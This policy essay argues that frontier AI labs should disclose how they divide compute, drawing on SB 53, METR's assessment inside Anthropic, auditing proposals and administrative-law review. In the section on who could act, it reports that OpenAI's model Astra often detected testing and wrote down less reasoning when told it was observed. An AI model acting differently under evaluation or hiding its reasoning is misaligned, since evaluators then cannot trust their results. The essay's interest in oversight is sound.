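California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release reports about new models and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply much of this nationally. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists what these measures have in common. His list includes reports on the risks of using models inside the company, but not how the company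 divides its compute among different uses.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document the compute they used to train a general-purpose model, but that information is mainly for regulators, and it covers single models rather than all the compute a lab uses. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

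None of these laws requires a lab to publish how it divides its compute. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs start by disclosing the split in their SB 53 frameworks, because California can fine a large developer for a materially false statement about whether it is following its framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 13 minutes of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. They want the disclosure to move as soon as possible to financial reports, or to a regulation with penalties large enough to deter a lab. Even then, they expect much of the benefit to come from inside the company, because a chief executive and board who might be liable for a false figure would check it carefully.

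Labs can also treat a legal document as a formality. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy. He worries that a company could do the same with any report the law requires.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best precedent for this kind of access is voluntary. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount, test results and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use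 of its models.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

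This makes it hard to judge a lab's pace from its compute alone. Anthropic's progress could have doubled without any change in a published split of its compute. It also weakens the cross-check that AI Futures Project proposes, because models might keep improving quickly after a real cut in research compute if AI was making the remaining research more productive.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose this, which it does in a note at the top, and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Without that disclosure, readers might have assumed that the limited public evidence was all METR had.

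METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company knew privately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates" how much development was accelerating, which readers could not have discovered from that version alone.

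While this assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced broader access. On 15 October it said it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design. Those redactions wouldn't obviously cover a broad breakdown of how Anthropic divides its compute. Mowshowitz thinks that in practice neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made a similar commitment, has fully delivered the employee-like access it promised.

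### Trade secrets, cost and the public's interest

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable for a training method, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its lead, and outsiders can't tell how many redactions were necessary.

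The case for secrecy is much weaker for broad shares of compute. Knowing that a rival uses 64% of its compute for capability research doesn't help anyone copy the research. Anthropic has already published one such figure, the 6% it uses for safety research.

Frequent figures could still reveal a lab's plans. If its research share jumped from 50% to 65%, rivals might guess that it had begun a large training run and time their own releases to match. To avoid this, the lab could publish its figures three months late but give its directors and the auditor the current ones straight away. The public would learn about a change after the lab had used the chips, but someone independent would know in time to object.

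Auditors may be able to check sensitive records without taking them away. Carly Tryens, writing for the auditing group AVERI, argues for letting auditors work inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where they can analyse a company's data without receiving all of it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the size and speed of training and inference compute among the facts a developer might prove to others without revealing its secrets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose rigorous outside assessment of labs' safety and security practices more generally.

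Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a problem with relying on an auditor's verdict, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about this that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. She thinks researchers need to see the evidence to develop such standards. By her reasoning, compute shares are among the easier things to audit, since chip-hours can at least be counted, but an auditor's private opinion should carry little weight on whether 6% is enough safety research. Fist and colleagues also favour public disclosure about how labs are automating their research, partly so that outside experts can build their own forecasts.

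Auditors would cost a large lab little compared with its compute. METR's assessment took roughly half a year of one person's time. If an auditor costs $500,000 a year, a permanent team of 20 would cost $10 million a year, or about 0.025% of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter rate. The lab would probably spend more than that on building the log, protecting its secrets and answering questions. The burden could be serious for a small developer, which is a reason to limit the duty to the largest labs.

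Competition law may be a bigger obstacle if labs want to act together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US courts could treat an agreement to slow development as an illegal deal between competitors to restrict output. A lab that publishes how it divides its compute runs less legal risk than one that agrees on a division with its rivals. A law requiring all labs to disclose this information would carry even less risk for them.

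### Written reasons for large changes

The percentage of compute a lab gives each project doesn't show why the lab moved chips between projects. Government agencies have long had to explain their decisions to people who know less than they do, including judges. In what US lawyers call hard-look review, judges check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons at the time, rather than inventing better ones later. They can usually do this without deciding whether the agency chose the best rule.

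US courts can reject a government agency's decision because the agency gave poor reasons for it. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration, which had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The court found that the agency had not properly explained why it dropped the rule, and made it reconsider. The court did not decide that the requirement was the best policy.

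*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies these ideas to decisions that people hand over to AI systems. In one example, an AI allocates a lab's limited resources for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The AI would have to explain its allocation, and a human would have to approve any huge shift. This approach could easily be adapted to compute budgets in general, though Caputo doesn't propose that.

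For instance, a lab could require a signed statement whenever the share of compute given to a broad category of work changes by more than five percentage points in a month. A named executive would explain what is changing, why, and which work will lose chips. In an emergency, the executive could file the statement two days after the change. Greg Brockman later described OpenAI's transfer of research compute to its image generator as sacrificing the future. Such a rule might have put that judgement on record early enough for someone to challenge it.

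Human approval will matter more as AI agents launch more experiments, because thousands of small jobs could add up to a change in research priorities that no manager chose. Dean and Larsen's log would help by letting people trace each job to the agent that started it.

Agencies usually must also publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. Caputo argues that this improves decisions because the people affected often know things that officials don't. A lab could publish its planned ranges for compute use in the coming year and respond to objections, though it couldn't do this for its daily queue.

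A company could satisfy all of these duties with bland paragraphs about "strategic priorities". An agency has to explain itself better because a court can overturn its decision. A lab would need someone with a similar power to send back inadequate explanations, most obviously a committee of independent directors.

### Who could act on the figures?

OpenAI's release of Astra shows how little testers can achieve with information alone, even when they have access and expertise. Testers found that the model could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that they told OpenAI before the release that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

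Someone reading a compute disclosure would have even less influence. California could punish a lab for lying about its safety share, but not for having a small one. Much the same would apply to shareholders, who could sue over misleading figures. Directors could order a change, but at several labs they depend on the founder whose decision they would be reversing. Staff might benefit more than most outsiders. If a lab reported that safety gets 15% of its compute, a safety researcher whose team's requests kept being refused could raise that figure with an auditor.

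Dario Amodei has argued that transparency laws should come first, because legislators need evidence before they can write good binding rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* replies that he also expects powerful AI within a year or two, which leaves little time to write those rules. In his latest essay on pacing, Amodei asks for more, including audited risk reports and embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz supports both, but doubts they will have much force unless the law specifies who judges the reports and what happens to a company that fails.

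President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, could also veto a federal bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs to proceed, but overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He sees a better chance for narrower measures such as whistleblower protections, which would at least help staff report a false compute figure.

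Publishing how a lab splits its compute could even reduce the amount that goes to safety. Investors would see the figures too, and some would ask why a lab with customers waiting gives so many chips to work that earns nothing. For disclosure to protect safety research, a legislature would have to require some consequence, such as a board review, whenever safety's share falls below a set level.
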